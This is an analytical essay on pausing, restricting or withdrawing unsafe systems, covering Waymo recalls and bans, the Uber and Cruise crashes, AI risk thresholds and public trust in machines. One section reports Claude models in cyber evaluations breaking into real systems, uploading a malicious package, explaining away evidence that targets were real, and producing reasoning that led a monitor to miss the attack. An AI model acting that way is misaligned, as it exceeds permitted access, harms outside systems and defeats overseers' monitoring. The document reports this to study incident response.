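On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and left Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The power cut affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the power cut caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog.

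A small imbalance between requests and workers is enough to cause long delays. Suppose ten workers can each answer one car's request a minute. They can easily handle five requests a minute, but at 20 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 20 minutes. Each waiting car may also block others.

Waymo says the power cut was the main cause of the gridlock and that its cars did well to cross more than 7,000 dark signals. The company says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It paused the service during the power cut and afterwards began giving its cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

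*WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes the same evening as a failure of the fleet. Cars stalled in intersections and blocked main roads, and at least one city official said they got in the way of emergency vehicles.

Both accounts can be true, but the critical one is more useful for judging the risk. Waymo doesn't say how many crossings went wrong. If 99% had succeeded, about 70 would still have failed, enough to block important junctions. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, but they didn't all depend on one office to tell them when to go. A delayed ambulance wouldn't appear in Waymo's crash rate.

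Many cars still got stuck at once after the software update. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos were stranded in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was reported hurt. San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

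A budget for these events would need its own limit, such as a maximum number of cars stopped in traffic lanes at once, and a rule that shrinks the fleet before it reaches that limit. Waymo did something like this in November 2026, when it tracked a storm, reduced its fleet in advance, and then paused service once streets flooded, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, but that is a much smaller problem than dozens of cars doing so.

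### Why frontier AI developers use capability thresholds

The developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use *capability thresholds* rather than *risk thresholds*. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of catastrophic harm. For example, a developer could require that releasing a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack larger than a certain size by more than a certain amount.

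Koessler and colleagues explain that capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. A company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon. To estimate the risk, it also has to know how many people want such a weapon, what else they would need, and how well society could stop them. It has few past incidents to learn from, and governments keep much of the relevant intelligence secret.

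Nobody knows how much risk a capability threshold allows, so a company might unknowingly accept a one in 1,000 chance of disaster from cyberattacks and a one in a million chance from biological weapons, then spend its safety money on the smaller risk. Risk thresholds put both dangers on the same scale. They also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

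But a company that can't change the limit may still manipulate the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no one person controls the result. For a biological weapon, the steps might be coming up with the idea, getting the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. This makes manipulation harder, but the result can still be inaccurate. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 32.

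Companies also have to decide what to compare their model with. Suppose five companies have similar models, and releasing any one of them would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, while releasing the other four would add nothing more. If each company assumes its competitors will release theirs anyway, all five can report that their own model adds no risk, even though the chance of an attack doubles.

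In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the estimates are still too weak for a larger role. Developers can't use a numerical limit to decide whether to release a model if nobody can tell whether the model's risk exceeds it.

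Publishing the numbers would still be worthwhile. If a company had to say that its threshold for biological weapons was meant to keep the yearly risk below one in 100,000, outside experts could challenge both the limit and the reasoning. Governments would eventually have to set the limit on total risk, because five companies could each stay within a limit they chose themselves and together exceed what the public would accept.

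## When should a single error stop a system?

A risk budget stops a system after a set number of errors, but some errors justify stopping it after one. A system with a low, well-measured failure rate will still fail occasionally, and its operator learns very little from a failure of the expected kind. Other failures expose a defect that nobody had counted, and every copy of the system may share it.

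### How much one crash changes the odds

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model of driverless car has one fifth of the human rate of serious crashes, and a 10% chance that it has five times the human rate. The cars then drive far enough that human drivers would average 0.5 serious crashes. Over that distance, safe cars would average 0.1 serious crashes and dangerous ones 2.5.

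The cars have one crash. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly one is 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 9.0%, if the cars are safe, and 2.5 × e^(−2.5), or 20.5%, if they are dangerous. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, weights each figure by the regulator's starting probability. The chance that the cars are dangerous becomes

(0.10 × 0.205) / (0.10 × 0.205 + 0.90 × 0.090) ≈ 20%.

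The same calculation for other numbers of crashes gives:

| Serious crashes | Chance that the cars are dangerous | Expected crash rate (human drivers = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any driving | 10% | 0.68 |
| None | 1% | 0.25 |
| One | 20% | 1.17 |
| Two | 86% | 4.34 |

After one crash, the cars are still four times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so a permanent ban would probably remove safe cars from the road. But dangerous cars would crash so much more often that the expected crash rate is now 17% above that of human drivers. Over the next month alone, stopping the cars at once would be slightly safer.

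A short pause followed by a trial makes more sense than a permanent ban. If the cars drive the same distance again, they will average about 0.08 more crashes than human drivers would. If they don't crash, the chance that they are dangerous falls to about 2%, and they will then prevent an average of about 0.35 crashes each time they drive that distance. A safety driver would reduce the trial's risk further. If the cars had crashed twice in the original distance, the case for a trial on public roads would be much weaker.

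The answer also depends on what the regulator believed before the crash. If the regulator put the chance that the car was dangerous at 1% instead of 10%, one crash raises that chance only to about 2%, and the expected crash rate stays 69% below the human rate. One crash pushes the expected rate above the human rate only if the initial chance was above about 8%. A serious crash may therefore be enough reason to stop a new car, but it can give a regulator little reason to stop one with a long, good record.

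An early crash is stronger evidence of danger than a late one. If the single crash comes in the first tenth of the distance, the chance that the cars are dangerous rises to 69%, because safe cars rarely crash so soon.

### A mistake that every copy would make

A crash count weighs all crashes equally, but how a crash happened can matter more than the total. If a speeding driver hits a driverless car waiting at a red light, we learn almost nothing about the software. If the driverless car instead turns the wrong way onto a freeway, every car running that software may do the same at that junction, whereas we learn little about other drivers when a person makes that turn.

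US recall law already treats defects separately from overall safety. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, regards a safety defect as a specific behavior or design fault that it can link to a pattern of harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that when NHTSA makes these decisions, it has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces harm on balance. This is sensible because a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that its maker should fix.

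A fatal crash in 2018 exposed such a fault in Uber's experimental driving software. On March 18, a Volvo SUV running the software hit a woman who was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to NTSB findings quoted by Bus and Motorcoach News, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. It kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", and recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the software to react to jaywalkers.

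People cross streets away from crosswalks every day, so any of Uber's test cars could have made the same mistake that night. Uber could see that it had to stop testing even without knowing its crash rate.

The human backup also failed. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one. The unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

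Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognized the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Replaying the crash is a good way to check that the software now handles that case, but it doesn't show that the company would find the next flaw before somebody died. The safety plan and the second driver matter more than the new code for finding flaws in time.

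### Cruise and the missing facts

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman finds five failures in the incident. The car accelerated toward someone in a crosswalk, didn't react to the collision in the next lane, and braked too late. Neither the car nor its support team seems to have called the emergency services, and after the impact the car lost track of the person beneath it. Koopman accepts that an ordinary driver might also have braked too late, because stopping in time required faster reactions than an alert human has. But no reasonable driver would have forgotten running someone over a few seconds earlier.

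A comparison with human drivers might excuse the Cruise car's first impact with the injured person, but not the dragging that followed. Pulling over after a collision is usually good behavior, but Cruise's software did it without checking where the person was. That was a design fault, however rarely it caused harm.

The fault was probably fixable, but California also had to decide whether it could rely on what Cruise said. The state suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, as Cruise confirmed in a statement quoted in techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023). The state's grounds included the safety of the cars and a finding that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman says news coverage focused on the company's lack of transparency about the dragging.

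Honest reporting matters for the statistics as well as for trust. In the earlier example, one crash raised the chance that the cars were dangerous to 20%. If the regulator learns of only half of all crashes, one reported crash raises that chance to 46%, because there may well be another unreported one. A regulator who can't trust the reports also can't check a repair, since the operator supplies most of the evidence that the repair worked.

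Koopman notes that Cruise claimed a much lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers. Even if the claim was right, it didn't show that Cruise had fixed this fault or reported it fully. California was right to leave Waymo's permits alone, because Waymo used different software and had not concealed anything about this crash.

### Correcting a fleet while it runs

A software recall often means sending cars an update rather than taking them off the road. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software before Waymo filed the paperwork.

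NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behavior, and some that had stopped for a school bus then incorrectly determined that they were blocking it. They drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

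On September 22, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. Engineers traced the cause in October, and the company installed the fix between November 5 and 17. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, though the report gives no figure.

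It was reasonable to correct the cars without grounding the fleet, because Waymo understood the cause and had a specific repair it could install in every car. But the repair may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether it had worked and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

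The repair may still have made a difference. The faulty release was on the road for about two months, while the later period lasted almost a year, so the later period could have more violations even at a much lower rate. The useful figure would be violations per stopped school bus the cars met.

At least one later violation had another cause. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly said no, and the car drove past, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Even a perfect fix to the original software might not have prevented this incident, so a check has to cover the whole service, including the people who advise the cars.

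### Restricting where a system works

Waymo restricted its cars after a single event in April 2026. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water, and slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the permanent repair.

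One car driving into floodwater was enough reason for Waymo to restrict its cars because the danger was obvious, all the cars shared the fault, and avoiding floods has few downsides. Waymo could impose the restriction before finishing a repair, but it depended on predicting where floods would occur. On May 21, Waymo paused its whole Atlanta service over flooding (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

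Waymo's faults in freeway construction zones were harder to contain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix that April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some precautions in place. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven cars making the same mistake in one day is strong evidence of a shared fault. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes.

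Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued as normal (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and California banned Waymo from its freeways. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, although the order applies only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and, separately, for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

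The ban is quite a moderate response to a fault that persisted after two attempts to fix it, especially since Waymo could keep driving in the cities where its safety record comes from. It looks severe if judged only as a response to three cars that hit nothing.

### AI agents that entered real systems

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

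Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found only six, or one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real system, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs came from three incidents, and in August Anthropic found a fourth that the search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

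But a low rate across all tests doesn't show how a model behaves in the situation that leads to harm. Anthropic later built a simulated version of that situation, with a task the model couldn't complete within the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate in a real system might be lower. The original rate of one in 23,500 still reflects how rarely the situation arose more than it reflects the model's restraint.

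Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right aims and behavior. The models had been told that nothing was real and seemed to believe it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and pursued their task recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

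One good outcome can be as misleading as one bad one, as re-running parts of the tests showed. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that another model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but in most re-runs that model kept attacking.

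Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions for resuming them. A monitor now ends a run if a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed and tell the model which systems are off limits. The company also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and part of it was still on hold at the end of August.

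Anthropic believes a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a sealed environment is much easier to check than the models' behavior. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it thinks that leaving out some training on respecting limits probably made Mythos 5 behave worse. One of its monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

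Restarting the tests in sealed environments was therefore easier to justify than giving the same model broad access to real systems with little supervision. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, and says the safeguards on its released models add protection the tests lacked. That is plausible, but Anthropic's tests before release had also failed to reveal the risk of misbehavior this serious.

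Anthropic was candid in ways that Cruise was not. It disclosed break-ins that the affected organizations it could reach had not noticed, and it withdrew an explanation that had been more favorable to the company. But Anthropic was still investigating itself, so its agreement to give METR access to its records and staff for an independent inquiry matters.

### Choosing the response

The harm a pause does depends on how much safe activity it stops along with the unsafe part. Based on Waymo's figures, its fleet has about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. If human drivers covered that distance instead, stopping a fleet of that size for eight weeks, roughly the time from the first known school-bus incident to the completed update, would lead to nearly 100 more injury crashes.

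A narrower restriction would have sacrificed far less safety. If streets near schools at the start and end of the school day account for 2% of Waymo's miles, keeping the cars off them at those times would allow about one more injury crash a month. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at those times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo pointed to its record with pedestrians and filed the software recall. The district's request was the better policy, because passing a stopped school bus can kill a child and a good average record with pedestrians doesn't show that an update has fixed this fault.

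A restriction works only if the operator knows where the fault can cause harm. Waymo could keep its cars away from likely floods and closed freeways, but Uber had to stop all of its cars because it couldn't keep them away from people who cross in the middle of a street. An operator that doesn't know the cause of a serious failure usually has to stop the whole system too, because it can't tell which uses are still safe.

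A regulator can also let a system return under tighter limits than before. The robotaxi company Pony.ai lost its California permit after its software switched off and a car hit barriers in the road. California State Assembly staff report that the company corrected the code immediately and recalled three vehicles, and that NHTSA saw no need to remove the vehicles permanently. The state restored the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver, so the company could test its correction with someone ready to take over if it failed.

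Permanent withdrawal makes sense when the possible harm is severe and the operator can't find a repair or can't show that it works. If the operator is dishonest, the regulator can withdraw that company's permit without banning other companies' cars. One bad crash rarely justifies a permanent ban on the technology.

Whoever orders a pause should also say what evidence will end it. California's freeway restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. After two failed corrections, Waymo's assurance that a third one works should not be enough to lift the restriction. By the 3/n rule, driving through 300 varied lane closures without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the cars now fail at fewer than one in 100. Waymo could stage many of those closures with cones and signs on a private track, without putting road workers at risk.

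## Why do people demand more of machines than of people?

In surveys, people say they want driverless cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. In experiments with other software, people often abandon an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, but they may trust a chatbot more than a person until someone shows them that the chatbot is wrong.

### Four to five times as safe

The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in China. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving traffic, read statements such as "one in every 10,000 people dies on the roads each year", and said whether they could accept that risk. For an equal share of each group to accept the risk of death, it had to be four to five times lower for self-driving traffic than for human-driven traffic. Because nobody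 compared the two kinds of car directly, the question didn't prompt people to say that machines should be better.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analyzed less serious harms as well. This is how many times as safe the self-driving cars had to be:

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
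| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

They also asked Korean students to imagine a taxi ride and rate their willingness to take it from 1 to 10. The average was about 6 for a human driver of average safety and 4.6 for an equally safe self-driving taxi. A different group imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe and averaged 5.6, which is not clearly different from the score for the human driver. Students were still more afraid of this safer taxi than of the one with a human driver.

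The same survey is a good reason not to turn these answers into a legal standard. Half of the Korean respondents would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about one person in 100,000 a year, but the real figure was over eight times that. In China, it was about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept. People in both countries use the roads anyway. The blog Unintended Consequences objects that what people say in a survey can differ from what they do, and that some respondents had never heard of self-driving cars. The ratio between the risks accepted for the two kinds of car is probably more reliable than either absolute figure, but respondents were still judging a car they had never ridden in.

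### Most people think they drive better than average

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three American studies on the causes of these demands. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the launch standard that saved the most lives in RAND's forecasts.

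The same people rated their own driving, and their median estimate was that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second study, 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers, and the median answer was the 76th percentile. In both studies, people who rated their own driving higher wanted a safer machine.

The third study casts doubt on the idea that overconfidence makes people demand more of self-driving cars. The researchers told half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't clearly change. Overconfidence may therefore accompany high demands on machines without causing them.

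The third study also shows that people want any hired driver to be better than average. They required a human driver to be at about the 68th percentile and a self-driving car at about the 79th. So even if they required no more of the car than of the human driver, well over half of the gap between the required standard and the typical driver would remain.

Someone who really does drive well has a good reason to refuse a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Bonnefon points out in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that such a person would be less safe letting the car drive. There may be many such people, because drunk drivers and other terrible drivers make the average much worse than the typical driver.

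Some people who think they are safer than the average driver are therefore right, although most people can't be in the top quarter. But being safer than average is a weak objection to a car with Waymo's record. By the company's count, its cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes. The median person in the first study claimed to have 34% of the average crash rate. Even if that person is right, and the same ratio holds for injuries, Waymo's cars would have about half that person's rate of injury crashes on the streets where they operate.

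### Dropping an algorithm that is winning

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the classic experiments on machine errors. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of information. Each participant first saw how well the model did, how well they did themselves, both, or neither, and then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

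In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, the human forecasts were off by almost twice as much as the model's. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the same data, gives the number who chose the model in each group, which works out as follows:

| What people saw before choosing | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 54% |
| Only their own results | 60% |
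| Only the model's results | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

People who saw both the model's results and their own were the least likely to choose the model, even though most of them had just seen it forecast better than they did. In another experiment, people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's results again made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. The effect is easy to exaggerate, though. Seeing the model's errors as well as their own lowered the share of people who chose it by about 12 percentage points, and nearly half of those who had seen no errors didn't choose it either.

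The common explanation that people want perfect predictions, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeats, doesn't fit the data very well. In every group, people thought the model was more likely than a human to get a forecast exactly right.

People expected far too much of both the model and themselves. Those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17, but the real figures were 6 and 2. Seeing the model's results roughly halved people's expectations of the model, and seeing their own did the same for their expectations of themselves, yet only their confidence in the model clearly fell.

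Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This is often true, but the ability to learn couldn't help them here because the bonus depended on a single forecast. The belief may be wrong for AI agents, since a company can correct every copy after one mistake, if the correction works.

People seem to mind a machine's errors less if they have some control over what it does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An office worker can edit an agent's draft, but a passenger in a robotaxi has very little control over the driving.

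### People can also trust machines too much

Some evidence suggests that people do not always judge machines more harshly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation for an operation than a computer's, but people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer.

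In the newest experiments, people trusted chatbots a great deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser that was either always right or always wrong. When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The last experiment compared AI and human advisers, and people relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the humans 65%.

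These results are compatible with the forecasting experiments. In both, trust in the machine started fairly high and fell when people saw its errors. A driverless car's errors are easy to see, because a crash makes the news. An AI agent's errors in a spreadsheet or a medical record may go unnoticed for months, so people may demand too much of cars and too little of office agents.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) seems to point the other way. In samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, people rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. But this measure counts every rejection of correct advice as aversion to algorithms. People also ignore good advice from other people, so the 45% figure alone doesn't show that they hold machines to a higher standard.

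### Do strange errors do more damage?

Machines sometimes fail at things people find easy, and many researchers suspect that this makes machines' errors harder to forgive. Braking late in heavy rain is a familiar mistake for a driver, but a self-driving car that goes past cones into a closed lane seems not to understand what it is doing, which makes people wonder what else it doesn't understand.

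*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 577 Americans and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each person watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

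Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were similar whether the tool got easy diagrams wrong (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the gap could be due to chance. However, one secondary measure, how useful people expected AI to be, fell more after errors on easy diagrams.

People also didn't overreact to the number of errors. A tool that succeeds five times in ten is worth about 44% less than one that succeeds nine times in ten, but bids fell by only 22%. Ten attempts are a small sample, so a cautious response was sensible. The experiment is weak evidence about cars, because people aren't afraid of a misplaced arrow in a diagram. But it suggests that people can judge a machine by its error rate when the stakes are low and they are paid to get it right.

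### Being safe and feeling safe

People don't see the harm that a safe machine prevents. If one company's cars drove half of all American miles at half the current death rate, they would prevent about 9,000 deaths a year and be involved in about 9,000 others. Reporters could name the company and the victim in each death that occurred, but nobody could identify the people who would have died without the cars.

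In his July 2026 essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin contrasts the San Francisco power cut, when stalled Waymos made the news though no one was injured, with the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes with human drivers on an average day. He argues that being safe and feeling safe are separate problems, and that solving the first may not solve the second. People in medicine have spent thirty years learning this. Press Ganey's *Patient trust isn’t built on performance and outcomes alone*, which discusses the essay, gives the example of a patient whose knee replacement goes perfectly but who overhears nurses arguing in the hallway.

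Slotkin is right that better crash statistics won't reassure everyone, but his comparison with the 115 deaths is unfair. Those deaths happened across the whole country, while Waymo drives so little that ordinary drivers covering the same distance would kill only about two people a year, so we would expect a day without a death from them too. The stalled cars were also a real fault of the fleet, so people had some factual basis for worrying about them.

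Slotkin's distinction also applies to people who feel safe when they aren't, like those who followed a chatbot that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. A company can learn to make its product feel safe whether or not it is. That is a reason to want proof of safety first, and to prefer reassurance that depends on it, such as published crash data and prompt admission of faults.

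### Will people judge every crash separately?

Koopman predicts that statistics will matter much less than the industry hopes. After each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and they will judge with hindsight and a high opinion of their own driving. If they think they would have avoided it, they will hold the crash against the company, which will get no credit for the crashes its cars avoided.

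Koopman accepts that people might become more forgiving if robotaxis proved to be 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers in fatal crashes. But he thinks much would still depend on what the crashes looked like. He imagines robotaxis cutting annual deaths from 40,000 to 40, with each of the 40 so horrific that it would look deliberate if a person had caused it. He doubts that things will turn out this badly, but uses the example to show that a good average safety record might do little to make people more forgiving.

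This is a prediction, and Koopman supports it mainly with the example of Cruise rather than survey data. The forecasting experiments give it some support, since people rejected a model even though they had just seen its better record. California's freeway ban fits it too, because a competent driver would have stayed out of the closed lanes. But Waymo has kept expanding despite bad headlines about school buses and floods. The hardest test of the prediction would be a fatal crash that was clearly the fault of a Waymo car, and that hasn't happened yet.

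Even if Koopman is right about how people will react, judging crashes one at a time is a poor way to compare human and machine drivers. It counts the machine's crashes that a person would have avoided, but not people's crashes that the machine would have avoided. To compare them fairly, we would also have to ask, after each of the roughly 100 deaths a day on American roads, whether a driverless car would have prevented it. Looking at single crashes is still a good way to find faults, as it was with Uber and Cruise.

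### Which demands are reasonable?

The clearest mistake is to abandon a machine for a human who performs worse when both track records are available and the stakes are the same. This cost people money in the forecasting experiments. Comparing a machine with an imaginary version of oneself is also a mistake.

Doubting a claim about safety is more reasonable. Liu and colleagues told people that the self-driving taxi was as safe as an average driver, and people still trusted its driving less. Lower trust explained their reluctance to accept the risk better than fear did, although fear mattered more for whether they would ride. They may not have believed the claim. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 20% chance that the real risk is five times what the company says. The expected risk is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times the stated one, so it makes sense to ask for a car that the company says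 is nearly twice as safe. To justify asking for 4.5 times, the passenger would have to be almost 90% sure that the claim was wrong. That much doubt might be reasonable for a new company that publishes nothing, but not for one with public crash reports covering hundreds of millions of miles.

Predicting that people will reject a machine is also different from arguing that they are right to. Liu and colleagues warn that a law requiring only equal safety would lack public support, but they also accept that requiring cars to be four or five times as safe could lead to many deaths, and they don't propose that regulators adopt their figures immediately. Bonnefon thinks it is morally acceptable to allow driverless cars once they have fewer crashes per mile than people, but he expects many people to refuse them anyway. A regulator can plan for that refusal without agreeing with it, much as a doctor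 might prescribe a slightly weaker drug that patients will actually take.

Most of these surveys also ask whether people would ride in the car or accept its risks, not whether the law should let others ride. If only 11% of people want a car that is 10% safer than average, the other 89% can stay out of it. Their reluctance limits the company's market, but it isn't a reason to stop the 11%. People outside the car don't get to choose, so the law has to protect them. For them, the car is an improvement if it is less likely to hit them than the driver it replaces. Pedestrians and cyclists may already see it that way. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which they viewed driverless cars more favorably than drivers did.

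## Can a system be safer on average and still be unacceptable?

A system can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable if it shifts danger onto people who gain nothing from the system or keeps making mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Koopman and Widen make this case about driverless cars. They want the cars to cause no more harm than human drivers do in the same conditions, but call this "a necessary but insufficient condition".

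They add other conditions. A car shouldn't shift risk onto vulnerable groups. It should almost never drive negligently, and it should be good at avoiding other people's mistakes. Its maker should follow the industry's own safety standards and fix any behavior that creates an unreasonable risk, whatever the car's overall record. The last condition is fairness, which includes whether a company can leave an employee to take the blame for its machine.

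Requiring makers to follow standards partly compensates for missing data. Measuring a new car's death rate takes years, and until then, following the standards is some evidence that the maker has looked for known dangers. This matters more for a newcomer than for Waymo, which already has data from hundreds of millions of miles.

### What the hypothetical cases test

Koopman and Widen imagine that driverless cars halve road deaths, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another case, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but driverless cars rolling through stop signs cause all the remaining deaths. The cases are meant to show that the total number of deaths can leave out something important, and Koopman and Widen don't expect either outcome.

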